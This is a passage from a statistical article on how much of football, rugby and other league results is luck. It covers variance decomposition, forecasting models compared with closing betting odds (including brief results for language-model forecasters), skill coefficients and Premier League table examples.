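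Subtracting the drift leaves a variance of 2.60 that nobody could predict from the teams' strengths, however closely they followed them. Heuer compared this with random scoring to find out whether form on a single day accounts for any of it. Matches averaged 2.86 goals, so independent Poisson scoring would give a variance of 2.86. The extra draws in real football reduce this by about 0.25, to 2.61. This is practically the same as 2.60, so factors that affect only one match can explain almost none of the remaining variance.

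This check improves on the two-halves test because a factor that lasted only one half would still add to the variance of the final goal difference. But the correction for draws (0.25) is larger than the drift (0.11) and the uncertainty in the 2.71 (0.06) combined. Because the correction comes from comparing actual results with the Poisson model, it could have absorbed some of any small increase in variance caused by form on the day. Fischer and Heuer also found that team strengths stayed steady across a season in five European leagues, but they note that this does not rule out fluctuations from one match to the next.

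### Effort, ability and luck in rugby

Fioravanti, Delbianco and Tohmé (2021), in *The Relative Importance of Ability, Luck and Motivation in Team Sports*, reached a very different conclusion about rugby union. They studied the 2020/21 season of the English Premiership, which had 12 teams, and divided the variance of the teams' win rates as follows:

| Part | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | 0.0114 | 30% |
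| Effort | 0.0156 | 41% |
| Ability | 0.0110 | 29% |
| Total | 0.0380 | 100% |

Luck is the variance that coin tosses would produce over 22 matches. Ability is the variance left after subtracting luck and effort from the total. If effort mattered this much, a large unobserved factor would explain many results, so the definition of effort is important. Fioravanti and colleagues define it as a team's tries in a match divided by its tries plus its attempts to score by kicking. They reason that tries are the hardest way to score, so a motivated team will go for them.

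They acknowledge that this may measure how attack-minded a team is. A more serious problem is that the ratio is calculated from the same match it is supposed to explain. Tries are worth five points, so a team that scores a try from a lucky bounce will have both a better result and a higher "effort".

Random scoring produces most of the variation in this ratio. In that season, teams averaged about 3.0 tries and 1.8 penalty attempts per match, and nearly every try brings an attempt at a conversion. If tries and penalty attempts came at random, with exactly these averages for every team, the ratio would have a variance of about 0.014 from match to match, almost as much as the 0.0156 that the researchers attribute to effort.

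The subtraction doesn't work either. The 0.0156 measures how much the ratio varies between single matches, whereas the other numbers describe win rates over a season. The ratio is also in different units from a win rate, so its variance cannot be subtracted to find ability. The similar weights for ability, effort and luck are therefore not evidence that effort decides rugby matches. A fair test would check whether a team's ratio in the first half predicts the second half after allowing for strength, as in football.

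Fioravanti and colleagues also built a statistical model of the points difference and examined three results that it explained badly, which they attributed to various kinds of luck. In one, Worcester lost 62–14 at home to Northampton. Worcester had changed ten players from the previous week and conceded six tries after a red card. A forecaster could not have predicted the red card but could have seen the ten changes on the team sheet. Anyone who knew how good the replacements were could have expected a heavier defeat, so part of this "luck" was an unobserved factor that the model could have included.

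### Randomness and causes too small to measure

These methods can show that part of the result behaves as random scoring would, but not that football is random in itself. In Heuer and Rubner's example, a good team is expected to score two goals and its weaker opponent one. The match could end 3–0 or, less often, 1–3, without either team playing differently from usual. They compare the difference between these results to whether a radioactive nucleus happens to decay within a given time.

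A deflected shot is more like a coin toss than the decay of a nucleus. The shot's path follows from the speed of the ball, its spin and the angle of the defender's leg, and somebody who measured a coin's launch precisely enough could in principle predict how it would land. According to standard quantum physics, no earlier event determines exactly when a nucleus will decay. Heuer makes the related point that examining a coin's shape might reveal a bias that a few tosses would not.

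The two-halves test cannot rule out a strict version of the hidden model, because it detects only rules that give a team an advantage throughout a match. A rule that fixed the exact minute of every goal could produce results with no link between the halves, just as a computer's random number generator follows a fixed rule but passes statistical tests for randomness. Results alone cannot disprove such a rule. But the rule would have to determine before kick-off how a ball will strike a defender's shin an hour later, and past results, line-ups and days of rest do not contain that information.

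## Whether better models and more information improve match forecasts

Stronger methods should keep improving forecasts from the same data if there is a hidden model to find, and new data should help if unobserved factors matter. Researchers have tried both, with bookmakers' odds as a demanding standard for comparison.

### Stronger methods on the same data

Fischer and Heuer gave the same information about more than 14,000 matches from five European leagues to a Poisson model and two machine-learning methods, which learn patterns from examples. The machine-learning methods were a small neural network and a random forest, which averages 100 decision trees. Each of the three methods assigned a probability to every goal difference from −10 to +10.

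They compared the forecasts by *cross entropy*, the ignorance score averaged over all matches, so lower is better. Undoing the logarithm turns this average into the typical probability that a method assigned to the actual goal difference.

| Method | Cross entropy | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for every match | 2.08 | 12.5% |
| Random forest | 1.92 | 14.7% |
| Neural network | 1.91 | 14.8% |
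| Poisson model | 1.90 | 15.0% |

Knowing how good the teams are clearly improves forecasts, but the choice of method hardly matters, since the gaps between the three methods are about as large as their margins of error. Adding other inputs, such as the teams' identities, made little or no difference. For the total number of goals in a match, even the best method barely improved on a forecast that was the same for every match (1.883 against 1.895), and Fischer and Heuer liken betting on the total to rolling dice.

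The inputs were each team's average goals for and against in all its other matches that season, including later ones. No real forecaster has later results, but the comparison is fair because all three methods had them. A bigger limitation is that a network given only season averages can't learn a rule about, say, days of rest or the order of results.

For the 2017 Soccer Prediction Challenge, Dubitzky, Lopes and colleagues published 216,743 results from 52 leagues and invited researchers to forecast 206 future matches. The published entries summarised the teams' records in different ways, but Fischer and Heuer note that the entries' ranked probability scores all lay between 0.2054 and 0.2087.

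Luck alone can separate two forecasters by more than that over 206 matches. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (Pitcan, 2026) compared a model with betting odds over 2,660 Italian matches. Its margin of error implies a standard error of about 0.004 for such a difference over 206 matches. The order of the 2017 entries therefore means little, and a modest real advantage could have gone unnoticed.

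Entrants in the larger 2023 challenge received 302,691 past results, could add any public data, and forecast 714 matches played in late April (Berrar, Lopes and Dubitzky, 2024, *A data- and knowledge-driven framework for developing machine learning models*).

| Forecast | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|
| Long-run frequencies of each result in the league | 0.2238 |
| The two teams' win, draw and loss rates that season | 0.2199 |
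| The organisers' best machine-learning model | 0.2113 |
| Average bookmakers' odds | 0.2063 |

The odds ranked first out of 28. The organisers' best model, a small neural network that they finished after the deadline, ranked fourth. It improved on the league frequencies by about 70% as much as the odds did. The odds beat it by 0.005, which is more than twice the standard error for 714 matches, so the difference is probably real.

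More complicated models did not do better. *Evaluating Soccer Match Prediction Models* (Yeung, 2024) reported strong results on past matches compared with the published 2017 models, but its entry scored only 0.2195 in the 2023 challenge. One of the organisers' methods scored 0.2689 with 18 inputs, much worse than a forecast that ignored the teams, and 0.2155 with three of those inputs. Another, simpler method counted the results of past matches between similar teams and scored 0.2117. It worked best when it described each team by its last 40 matches on average, more than a full season. This fits the evidence that team strength changes slowly and recent results are noisy.

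The odds came 14th of 26 at forecasting exact scores, behind a rule that gave every match in a league the same score. Berrar and colleagues found this hard to explain. A likely reason is that they took the most likely score from the odds, often 1–1, while the contest measured squared errors in goals. A forecast close to the average number of goals does better on that measure, even if that exact score is less likely.

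Newer methods also use data on individual players. *Player-Team Heterogeneous Interaction Graph Transformer for Soccer Outcome Prediction* (2025) reports that a neural network modelling how players and teams interact predicted 52.19% of results correctly. The published 2017 entries predicted between 51% and 54% correctly, but on different matches. None of the methods in the 2025 comparison predicted more than 37% of draws correctly, but this isn't necessarily a fault. Even when two football teams are equal, each is usually more likely to win than to draw, so a forecaster who names the most likely result should almost never name a draw.

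### Chances, shots and expected goals

New data have improved match forecasts more than new methods have. In *Towards the perfect prediction of soccer matches*, Heuer and Rubner used the first 17 matches of each Bundesliga team's season to forecast its goal difference over the last 17, for the seasons from 1995/96 to 2010/11.

| What the forecaster knows at mid-season | Correlation with later goal difference | Share of variance explained |
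|---|---|---|
| Goal difference so far | 0.56 | 31% |
| Chances created minus chances conceded | 0.65 | 42% |
| The team's exact strength | 0.73 | 53% |

The last row is an upper limit on forecast accuracy. Team strengths had a variance of 0.21, and the random part of a single match had a variance of 2.95, which shrinks to 2.95/17 = 0.17 in an average over 17 matches. Strength accounts for slightly more than half of the variance in that average, and even someone who knew it exactly could not predict the rest. Using scoring chances instead of goals closes about half of the gap to this limit.

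Teams differ much less in finishing skill than they seem to. On average, 24% of chances became goals, but over a season the rate ranged among teams from about 15% to 35%. Heuer and Rubner measured how quickly this spread shrank as they included more matches, and estimated that teams' true rates have a standard deviation of only about 1.3 percentage points. A team has about 200 chances in a season, so luck alone would give its rate a standard deviation of about 3 points. A team's goals therefore depend mostly on how many chances it gets and on luck in finishing them.

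Suppose a team always has six chances per match and scores from each with a probability of 24%. A forecaster who knows this predicts the average of 1.44 goals, and the forecast error has a variance of 1.09, all from luck in the next match. If a forecaster saw only the last match's goals and predicts the same number, the variance is 2.19, because luck in both matches adds to the error. The advantage is similar in real data, where chances from 10 matches are about as informative as goals from 21.

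The gain is much smaller for a single match. When a team's strength was estimated from half a season's goals, the typical error was 0.30 goals per match. Using scoring chances from that half-season and the season before reduced it to 0.19. The errors for two opponents then add 0.07 to the variance of the forecast error for their match, instead of 0.18. But luck adds nearly 3, so the better data reduce the squared error by only about 4%. Perfect knowledge of strength would reduce it by another 2% or 3%.

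Kicker's journalists judged what counted as a chance. Expected goals measure chances more systematically. A model gives every shot a probability of becoming a goal, based on similar past shots, and adds up the probabilities for each team. *Leicester's Tale* (2026) gives the same reason for using expected goals as Heuer and Rubner gave for using chances: shots are much more frequent than goals, so they carry less randomness.

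Csurilla and Csató (2026) studied 1,394 Champions League and Europa League matches in *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions*. The difference in expected goals was easier to forecast than the actual goal difference and had half its variance. This doesn't make the winner easier to forecast, because the result also depends on luck in finishing, which expected goals leave out.

Expected goals don't count attacks that nearly led to a shot. *Beyond Expected Goals* (2025) found that measures that do count them predicted a team's later scoring better than standard expected goals did. A team's ability to create shots was also a more consistent indicator than the quality of its shots.

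Pitcan had no expected-goals data for the older Italian seasons and used shots on target instead. Forecasts from shots on target alone were slightly worse than forecasts from goals (0.2001 against 0.1972), perhaps because a tap-in and a hopeful long shot count the same. But the best mixture of the two gave shots a weight of 35%, so they did contain some information that goals did not.

Squad values add a different kind of information, because they reflect transfers before the new players have played. Csurilla and Csató compared Transfermarkt's squad values with Elo ratings, which rise and fall with a team's results. They fixed both before the season and tested them on 600 matches. The two measures forecast results almost equally well, and combining them helped only modestly. They overlap a lot, since the gap between opponents on one measure had a correlation of 0.88 with the gap on the other.

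### Adding an expert's judgement

Constantinou, Fenton and Neil (2012) added their own judgement to their model, *pi-football*, because some information is in no public data set. The model first made a forecast from each team's points in the current and previous seasons, then adjusted its probabilities using their ratings of form, missing players, motivation, the manager's situation and fatigue. They published forecasts for all 380 Premier League matches of 2010/11 before kick-off, which rules out hindsight.

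The benchmark was the average odds of 28 to 40 bookmakers, with the margin removed. The model alone was significantly less accurate than the odds (p = 0.002). After the adjustments, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.13), and the researchers concluded that their forecasts were on par with the bookmakers'. But the odds were still more accurate over the season, and 380 matches may be too few to detect a real difference. Both tests compare the model with the odds, so neither directly shows that the adjustments helped.

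Of the 17 adjustments that most changed a match's forecast score, 11 improved the forecast. If each adjustment were equally likely to help or hurt, at least 11 would help about 17% of the time. Before Sunderland played Wolves in May 2011, the researchers raised Wolves' chance of winning from 17% to 33%, and Wolves won. Before Manchester United played Fulham that April, they cut United's chance from 76% to 40%, and United won.

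They also simulated £1 bets whenever their probability was at least five percentage points above the bookmaker's. The profit was 2.9% on 109 bets at average odds, 8.4% on 169 bets at the best available odds, and 9.5% on 123 bets at William Hill's odds. The winning bets paid about three times the stake, so the profit on 120 such bets has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. With a threshold of one point instead of five, the bets lost money at all three sets of odds. These profits are therefore weak evidence that judgement can beat the bookmakers.

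### Closing odds

The hardest public benchmark for match forecasts to beat is the closing odds, the last prices before kick-off. By then, the teams have usually announced their line-ups, and bookmakers have adjusted their prices in response to bets from well-informed people.

Pitcan tested a Poisson model with the Dixon–Coles correction against closing odds in seven Serie A seasons, from 2019/20 to 2025/26. The average ranked probability score, where lower is better, was 0.1905 for the odds and 0.1972 for the model, and the odds did better in every season. Forecasts based only on the long-run frequencies of home wins, draws and away wins scored 0.2318, so the model's improvement over that baseline was 84% as large as the odds' improvement.

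A less accurate forecast can still be useful if it contains something the better one lacks. Pitcan tested this by mixing them:

combined probability ∝ (odds probability)^(1−w) × (model probability)^w

Pitcan combined the model's forecast with the betting odds, giving the model a weight w between 0 (odds only) and 1 (model only). The best w over six earlier seasons was zero, and every increase in w made the forecast worse in both those seasons and the later ones. Shots on target had improved forecasts based on goals, but they also got a weight of zero when combined with the odds. Pitcan concludes that "the binding constraint is information, not method."

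The closing odds were slightly too cautious about home wins, so clear favourites won a little more often than the odds implied. Correcting for this improved the forecasts by too little to distinguish from luck.

A bettor could forecast slightly better than the odds and still lose money because of the bookmaker's margin. With a margin of 5.3%, a bet with a true chance of 50% pays 1.90 times the stake instead of 2.00, so the bet would need a 52.7% chance of winning to break even.

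Mistakes can also make a model appear to beat the odds. Pitcan's audit deliberately added a one-line error that gave the model results from just after the forecast date. The model's score improved by 0.0123, easily enough to beat the odds. A claim to have beaten the odds is more convincing if the forecaster published the forecasts before the matches.

Language models can search for team news, but so far they have at best matched the betting odds. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) recorded forecasts by seven models for all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. They used the Brier score, the sum of the squared errors of the three probabilities, where lower is better. The best model effectively tied with the closing odds, scoring 0.497 to their 0.498. Web search improved the models' average from 0.535 to 0.512, but forecasting two hours before kick-off instead of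 a day before gained only 0.002. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) tested four models on the same matches. None beat the odds, though the best came within 0.002. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had models build their own betting strategies for the 2023/24 Premier League season. Every model lost money on average, and the best lost 8%. These results describe models available by mid-2026, and the World Cup's 104 matches are too few to separate forecasters this close.

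### Does agreement show a ceiling?

Forecasts from Poisson models, neural networks, squad values and language models are similar in quality, and none is clearly better than the closing odds. If a powerful rule could be learned from public data, some of these attempts should have found part of it and beaten the others, so their similar results are evidence of a limit on forecast accuracy. Such a limit fits Heuer's estimates that about 13% of the variance in a match was foreseeable from team strength in earlier Bundesliga seasons, and 20% to 23% in later ones.

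The evidence is weaker than the number of attempts suggests, because the forecasters are not independent. Most of the models learned from the same past results. In the World Cup test by Ding and colleagues, the language models' probabilities of a win for the first-named team correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by the odds. They picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches. Forecasters who use the same information also miss the same things, so they can agree with each other even when much more accurate forecasts are possible.

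Real improvements in forecasts also change the scores very little. The previous section estimated that the match-day factors outsiders miss have a standard deviation of at most roughly 0.28 goals. Suppose a forecaster knew that one of two otherwise equal teams had an advantage of that size. The correct forecast would move from 38% for each team to 44% for the favoured team and 32% for the other, with the draw staying at 24%. This would improve the expected ranked probability score by only about 0.004. It would take about 800 such matches for the improvement to reach twice its standard error, and the 2023 challenge had 714.

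A secret model may also be hard to detect from the closing odds. A gambler who had one would bet early and the bookmakers would move their prices, so the closing odds would include some of what the gambler knew. Somebody could therefore be beating the earlier odds even though models seldom beat the closing ones. Grady and colleagues describe how Bill Benter used a computer model to find bets with favourable odds on horse races in Hong Kong. He improved the model by combining its probabilities with those implied by the public's bets.

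Bookmakers don't seem to have much special insight into when goals will come during a match. *Do Betting Markets Sense a Goal Coming?* (2025) found that before a team scored, live Bundesliga odds shifted toward it no more than its expected goals justified. But a club may still know things before kick-off that the market does not.

Pitcan did not test private information such as training loads or tactical plans, and expects any remaining advantage to come from it. A club's staff could test this by writing down probabilities before every match and comparing them with the closing odds. If their inside knowledge improved their forecasts by 0.004 per match, a club with 38 league matches a season would need about 21 seasons to show it.

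## How much of a final league table is chance

Over a season, lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out, so chance should matter less in a final table than in a single match. To measure how much chance remains, statisticians work out the table that equally strong teams would produce and compare it with a real one.

### A league of equals

Suppose 20 equally strong teams play a Premier League season, and every match has a 46.5% chance of a home win, a 25.6% chance of a draw and a 27.9% chance of an away win. These are the actual frequencies in the 9,500 matches that Li and colleagues studied. A home match is then worth, on average,

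3 × 0.465 + 0.256 = 1.651 points

and an away match 1.093 points. The variance of the points from one match is the average of the squared points minus the square of the average. For a home match that is

9 × 0.465 + 0.256 − 1.651² = 1.715

and for an away match it is 1.572. Each team plays 19 of each, so its season total has an average of 19 × (1.651 + 1.093) = 52.1 points and a variance of 19 × (1.715 + 1.572) = 62.5. The standard deviation is 7.9 points.

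The highest of 20 random values from a normal distribution (the bell curve, which season totals closely follow) lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest lies equally far below it. In a league of 20 equally good teams, the champions would therefore have about 67 points and the bottom team about 37. The champions would finish nearly four points ahead of the runners-up on average, and three teams would still be relegated.

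The table compares this league with the real Premier League of 2025/26.

| Position | League of equals (average) | Premier League 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 85 (Arsenal) |
| 2 | 63 | 78 (Manchester City) |
| 3 | 61 | 71 (Manchester United) |
| 5 | 58 | 60 (Liverpool) |
| 10 | 53 | 52 (Chelsea) |
| 17 | 45 | 41 (Tottenham) |
| 18 | 43 | 39 (West Ham) |
| 19 | 41 | 22 (Burnley) |
| 20 | 37 | 20 (Wolves) |

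The real teams were clearly not equal. In a league of equals, a team would reach 85 points less than once in a thousand seasons. But most of the difference was at the top and bottom of the table. Fifteen of the 20 teams finished within two standard deviations of the average, between 36 and 68 points. The exceptions were Arsenal, the two Manchester clubs, Burnley and Wolves.

Some real leagues look like a league of equals. *European Football*, from Understanding Uncertainty, a Cambridge University project on explaining risk, describes the Scottish Second Division in 2002/03, where all the teams finished with between 36 and 59 points after 36 matches each. With ten equal teams and the English frequencies, the expected range is about 38 to 61, which is just as wide. *European Football* concludes that Cowdenbeath, who finished bottom, were no worse than anyone else, only the unluckiest. That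 goes a little too far, because the points are also consistent with small differences in strength. If there were any, Cowdenbeath were more likely to be among the weaker teams than the stronger ones.

### The skill coefficient

Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo (2017), in *Luck is Hard to Beat*, turned this comparison into a single number, the *skill coefficient*:

φ = (s² − σ²) / s²

Here s² is the variance of the teams' actual points, and σ² is the variance expected if all the teams were equally strong. φ is the share of the variance that chance does not explain, so chance's share is 1 − φ. If the teams are equal, φ should be close to 0, and it gets closer to 1 as the differences in strength grow.

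In 2025/26 teams averaged 51.8 points, with a variance of 238 (a standard deviation of 15.4). Chance accounted for 62.5 of that variance, or about 26%, so φ = (238 − 62.5)/238 = 0.74.

The Cambridge statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleagues had made the same calculation in Plus in 2008. For the 2006/07 Premier League they found an actual variance of 238.7 and a chance variance of 61, so chance's share was again about a quarter. They later put it at 21% for 2008/09. For 2007 to 2016, Aoki and colleagues report a φ of around 0.77 in England, 0.80 in Spain and 0.63 in Brazil, so chance's share was about 23%, 20% and 37%.

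Heuer and Rubner reached a similar result for Germany with a different method, based on how the spread of goal differences changes over a season. Chance made up about 95% of the variance after one match and still 30% at the end. Its share was somewhat larger for points than for goal difference, which makes goal difference the better guide to a team's strength.

Mauboussin's measure of luck is the same idea as 1 − φ. Gilbert and Wells's objection that the measure ignores the schedule hardly applies to a double round robin.

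A league of equals overstates the luck in a real league, because some real matches are one-sided and their results vary less. Wolves won three matches, drew 11 and lost 24. If those proportions were their true chances in every match, the standard deviation of their points total due to luck would be about 5, compared with 7.9 for a team among equals. Allowing for this throughout the 2025/26 table lowers chance's share from 26% to a little over 20%.

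### Leagues that pass for random

Aoki and colleagues calculated φ for 1,503 seasons of 198 football, basketball, volleyball and handball leagues in 84 countries between 2007 and 2016. To test whether luck alone could explain a season, they simulated its fixtures many times, treating the teams as equal and using that season's frequencies of home wins, draws and away wins. They classed the season as random if its real φ fell inside the range that covered 95% of the simulations.

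By this test, chance alone could explain 18% of the handball seasons and 7% of the football seasons, but fewer than 1% of the volleyball seasons and none of the basketball seasons. They attribute the difference to the number of scores in a match. That explanation fits football and basketball but not handball, where the two teams usually score more than 50 goals combined. Closely matched teams or short seasons are more likely explanations for handball.

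Their coefficient for the NBA, always above 0.95, also looks too high. If coin tosses decided every game, teams' win totals would have a standard deviation of 4.5 over 82 games. For φ to reach 0.95, the actual standard deviation would have to be 20 wins, with a typical good team winning about 61 games and a typical bad one 21. The team strengths estimated from betting odds in an earlier section imply a standard deviation of about 12 wins and a φ of about 0.87.

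A season can also be more even than chance would make it, which makes φ negative. The lowest value was −1.93, in Algeria's top football division in 2014/15, where all 16 teams could still mathematically win the title with four rounds left. Aoki and colleagues think there is almost no possibility of a random competition producing this. A rough calculation suggests that 16 equal teams would finish this close together slightly less than once in 100 seasons. But this was the most extreme of 1,503 seasons, some of them between nearly equal teams, so it could well be chance.

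When a season did not look random, the researchers removed the team whose points were furthest from the average, deleted all its matches and recalculated φ, repeating this until the season passed the test for randomness. In Spain's top division, they had to remove an average of 3.2 of the 20 teams. Real Madrid were among them in all ten seasons and Barcelona in nine. In the Premier League the average was 4.9 teams. In the NBA they had to remove between 17 and 25 of the 30.

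Aoki and colleagues' test is too weak to establish that what is left of the Spanish league is "essentially a random shuffle", as they describe it. With about 20 teams, the simulated range for equal teams reaches up to a φ of about 0.4, so strength could account for 40% of the variance in points and the league would still pass as random. The procedure also chooses which teams to remove by their results, so it tends to remove the luckiest good teams and the unluckiest bad ones, which makes the rest look more alike than they are. It is safer to conclude that one season's results can't separate most of the Spanish teams outside the top few.

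### How often the best team finishes top

If chance accounts for a quarter of the variance, the champions may not be the best team. An analysis in Plus treated each team's average points per match in 2006/07 as an estimate of its true quality, then simulated thousands of possible sets of true qualities. Manchester United, the champions, were the best team in 53% of the simulations, and Chelsea in 31%. Only those two teams were clearly better than average, and only Charlton and Watford were clearly worse.

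Relegation was even less certain. The probability of truly being one of the three worst teams was 77% for Watford, 47% for Charlton and 30% for Sheffield United, who all went down. It was 28% for both Wigan and Fulham, who stayed up. These estimates start from the teams' actual points without pulling them toward the average, so they probably slightly exaggerate the differences between the teams.

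*Randomness in Competitions* (Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues, 2012) uses a simpler model with one parameter, the *upset probability* q. The weaker team wins any match with probability q, however weak it is, and there are no draws. If q is 0, the better team always wins, and if q is 0.5, every match is a coin toss.

They estimated q by going through past seasons in order and counting how often the winner was below the loser in the standings at the time. They then ranked the teams of an imaginary league from strongest to weakest, simulated seasons of realistic length, and recorded how often the strongest team finished with the best record.

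| League | Games per team | Upset probability | Best team finishes top |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLB (baseball) | 162 | 0.44 | 31% |
| NFL (American football) | 16 | 0.37 | 30% |
| NHL (ice hockey) | 80 | 0.41 | 32% |
| NBA (basketball) | 80 | 0.37 | 45% |

In three of the four leagues, the best team finishes top less than a third of the time. A season is still far better at finding the best team than picking one of about 25 at random, which would succeed 4% of the time. Baseball games are more random than NFL games, but baseball's longer season almost exactly makes up for this. Ben-Naim and colleagues speculate that leagues compete for public interest and so drift toward a level of randomness that fans enjoy, but four leagues are too few to test this.

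The best team so often misses out because the next few teams are nearly as good. In the baseball version of the model, the best team wins 56% of its games and the second-best 55.5%. Over 162 games, that is a difference of less than one win, while the standard deviation due to luck in each team's total is more than six wins. Ben-Naim and colleagues calculate that in a league of N teams, roughly the top √N have a realistic chance of finishing first, which for 20 teams means four or five, and the weakest teams have almost no chance. In a 16-team league with q = 0.4, each of the top four teams is more likely to win the title than in a knockout tournament, and each of the other 12 is less likely.

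A longer season would reduce the role of chance, but only slowly. In a league of N teams, the gap between neighbouring teams' win rates is proportional to 1/N. The luck in a win rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√(games played), so each team needs a number of games proportional to N² before luck becomes smaller than the gap. With 20 teams and q = 0.4, the best team would need about 12,000 games, or about 300 Premier League seasons, to have a 95% chance of being ahead of the second-best.

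These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that q is the same for every pair of teams, which Ben-Naim and colleagues acknowledge is a very significant one. It makes the top teams close in strength, whereas a real league can have one or two teams far better than the rest. The standings in the first weeks of a season are also a poor guide to strength, so some of the counted "upsets" were wins by the better team. Both problems probably make the model's estimates too low. The 53% for Manchester United can be compared with these estimates because, over many seasons, the share of best teams that become champions must equal the share of champions that are the best team. The 53% is higher than any of the American figures, but it describes a single season.

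### Tiers instead of places

A league table puts 20 teams in strict order even when their results don't show a difference in strength between some of them. The model that Li and colleagues fitted to 25 Premier League seasons allows teams to have exactly equal strengths. It limits the sum of the gaps in strength between all 190 pairs of teams. To meet the limit, it changes the teams' estimated strengths as little as possible, which often reduces small gaps to exactly zero. Teams with equal strengths form a *tier*.

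The total gap also measures how unequal a season was. Li and colleagues let seasons share a limit on this gap, without fixing the number of different limits in advance. The model most often produced two limits, 97 for the more equal seasons (those before 2005/06, and 2010/11) and 155 for the rest.

The totals correspond to an average gap between two teams of 0.51 in the first group and 0.82 in the second, on the model's scale. On neutral ground, a team with the smaller advantage would win 46% of the time, draw 30% and lose 24%. A team with the larger advantage would win 54%, draw 27% and lose 19%. The change is noticeable, but even in the less equal era a typical favourite drew or lost nearly half its matches.

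In 2010/11 the model sorted the teams into six tiers, with Manchester United alone at the top and many of the clubs in a broad group near the bottom. An earlier study by Basini and colleagues, which sorted teams into blocks, gave an 80% probability that the whole league formed a single block that season. In 2006/07, when Manchester United finished 61 points ahead of Watford, the model produced ten tiers.

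The ten tiers in 2006/07 are the model's best single grouping, and the evidence for any one boundary between them may be weak. They therefore need not conflict with the analysis in Plus, which could confidently separate only four teams from that season's average. When Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated seasons with two or three tiers, it recovered them well but not perfectly. Ten tiers are harder to recover from a 380-match season.

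One of those boundaries put Arsenal in a higher tier than Liverpool, although both finished on 68 points. Li and colleagues note that Arsenal beat Manchester United twice while Liverpool lost to them twice, but they call the example illustrative rather than conclusive. Draws may explain the difference better. A draw earns a third of the points for a win in the table, but the model treats it as halfway between a win and a defeat. Arsenal had 11 draws and eight defeats, and Liverpool had eight draws and ten defeats, so Arsenal's record looks better by the model's standard, regardless of the opponents.

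### A two-point gap

On the last day of the 2025/26 season, Tottenham beat Everton 1–0 and finished 17th with 41 points. West Ham beat Leeds 3–0 but finished 18th with 39 and were relegated. Heard and Bailer (2026) calculate in *English Premier League* that 39 points would have been enough to avoid relegation in 18 of 31 seasons. From 2016 to 2026, the team in 18th place averaged 32.6 points.

The total needed to stay up was high because points were spread more evenly than usual among the top 18 teams. The top six won a total of 416 points, about 30 fewer than the 2016 to 2026 average in Heard and Bailer's figures. The four teams just above the relegation places each had about four more than usual for their position. West Ham had also gone down with 42 points in 2002/03, the most for any relegated team since the league moved to 20 clubs.

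With four matches left, West Ham were two points ahead of Tottenham, and Opta gave Tottenham a 59% chance of relegation and West Ham 38%. Tottenham then took seven points to West Ham's three. West Ham lost 19 matches. If they had won any one of those against a team other than Tottenham, they would have had 42 points and Tottenham would have gone down.

A two-point gap is very weak evidence of which team was better. Luck gives each team's total a standard deviation of about 7.9 points, so the gap between two equally strong teams has a standard deviation of 7.9 × √2, or about 11 points. To estimate the probability that the team with more points is the stronger one, we can assume that strengths across the league follow a normal distribution and that φ is 0.74, as in 2025/26. The best estimate of the true gap is then 74% of the observed gap, with a standard deviation of about 9.6 points.

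| Gap in final points | Probability that the higher team is stronger |
|---|---|
| 2 | 56% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 20 | 94% |
| 30 | 99% |

Points alone give a 56% chance that Tottenham were better than West Ham. Their goal differences, −9 and −19, raise it to about 75%. On points, the lowest-placed team with about a 95% chance of being better than West Ham was Liverpool, who finished fifth, 21 points ahead. Arsenal's seven-point lead over Manchester City gives a 70% chance that Arsenal were the better team, and the two teams' goal differences were almost the same, at +44 and +42.

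This is compatible with strength explaining three quarters of the variance, because the teams furthest from the average contribute most to variance. Arsenal, Manchester City, Manchester United, Burnley and Wolves accounted for 85% of the variance in the 2025/26 table. The league's high φ comes mainly from these five teams, so it is a poor guide to the order of the other 15.

The number of teams matters too. Points ranged from 20 to 85, a spread about eight times the standard deviation from luck. But with 20 teams in that range, neighbours were on average only 3.4 points apart, less than half that standard deviation. Teams in the middle were closer still, with only five points between Sunderland in seventh and Everton in 13th.

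Sunderland qualified for the Europa League with 54 points and Brighton for the Conference League with 53, while Brentford, also on 53, missed out because of their goal difference. Sunderland conceded six more goals than they scored and would have finished 14th in a table ranked by goal difference.

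## How well final league positions can be forecast

Luck affects every team's points total, so even a forecaster who knew in August exactly how strong each team was would get the final table wrong. *From identification of random contributions to determination of the optimum forecast* contains an estimate of how wrong. Heuer treated points in the same way as goal difference, measuring how much Bundesliga teams' averages over n matches varied:

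variance = 0.12 + 1.55/n

As before, the first number comes from strength. The 1.55 includes another 0.12 for the opponents' strengths, which leaves a variance of 1.43 for luck in a single match. Luck therefore has a standard deviation of √(17 × 1.43) = 4.9 points over half a season of 17 matches, and 4.9 × √2 = 6.9 points over a full season.

By the same formula, a forecaster who gave every team the same total would miss by about 14 points, so perfect knowledge of each team's strength would halve the error. Heuer compares this minimum error with that of a 2013/14 Bundesliga forecast by Cintia and colleagues, who measured teams by their passing and missed by 9.1 points, which is 1.7 times the minimum in terms of variance. Cintia and colleagues could reduce their error, perhaps to below the minimum, by allowing for how efficiently each team had turned attempts into goals. Heuer objects that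 this efficiency is known only after the season, so the improved version is not a forecast.

### From points to places

A seven-point error in a team's forecast total can shift its forecast position by one place or by five. Beggs, Bond and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden dynamics of soccer leagues*, calculated the average points total for each place over 22 Premier League seasons, from 1995/96 to 2016/17. The table below shows the places that result from adding seven points to these averages or subtracting seven from them.

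| Place | Average points | Nearest place with 7 points more | Nearest place with 7 points fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 79.3 | 1st | 3rd |
| 6th | 61.1 | 4th | 8th |
| 12th | 46.1 | 8th | 17th |
| 17th | 38.5 | 12th | 19th |

Teams in adjacent places from 10th to 17th were one or two points apart on average, so an ordinary amount of luck can take a mid-table team close to the European places or to relegation.

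In a real season, luck affects all 20 teams. Suppose that strength and luck are both normally distributed, and that luck accounts for slightly less than a quarter of the variance in points, as in recent Premier League seasons. A forecaster who knew every team's exact strength would then misplace the average team by about two and a half places, compared with 6.7 places if the teams were ranked at random.

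### Last year's table

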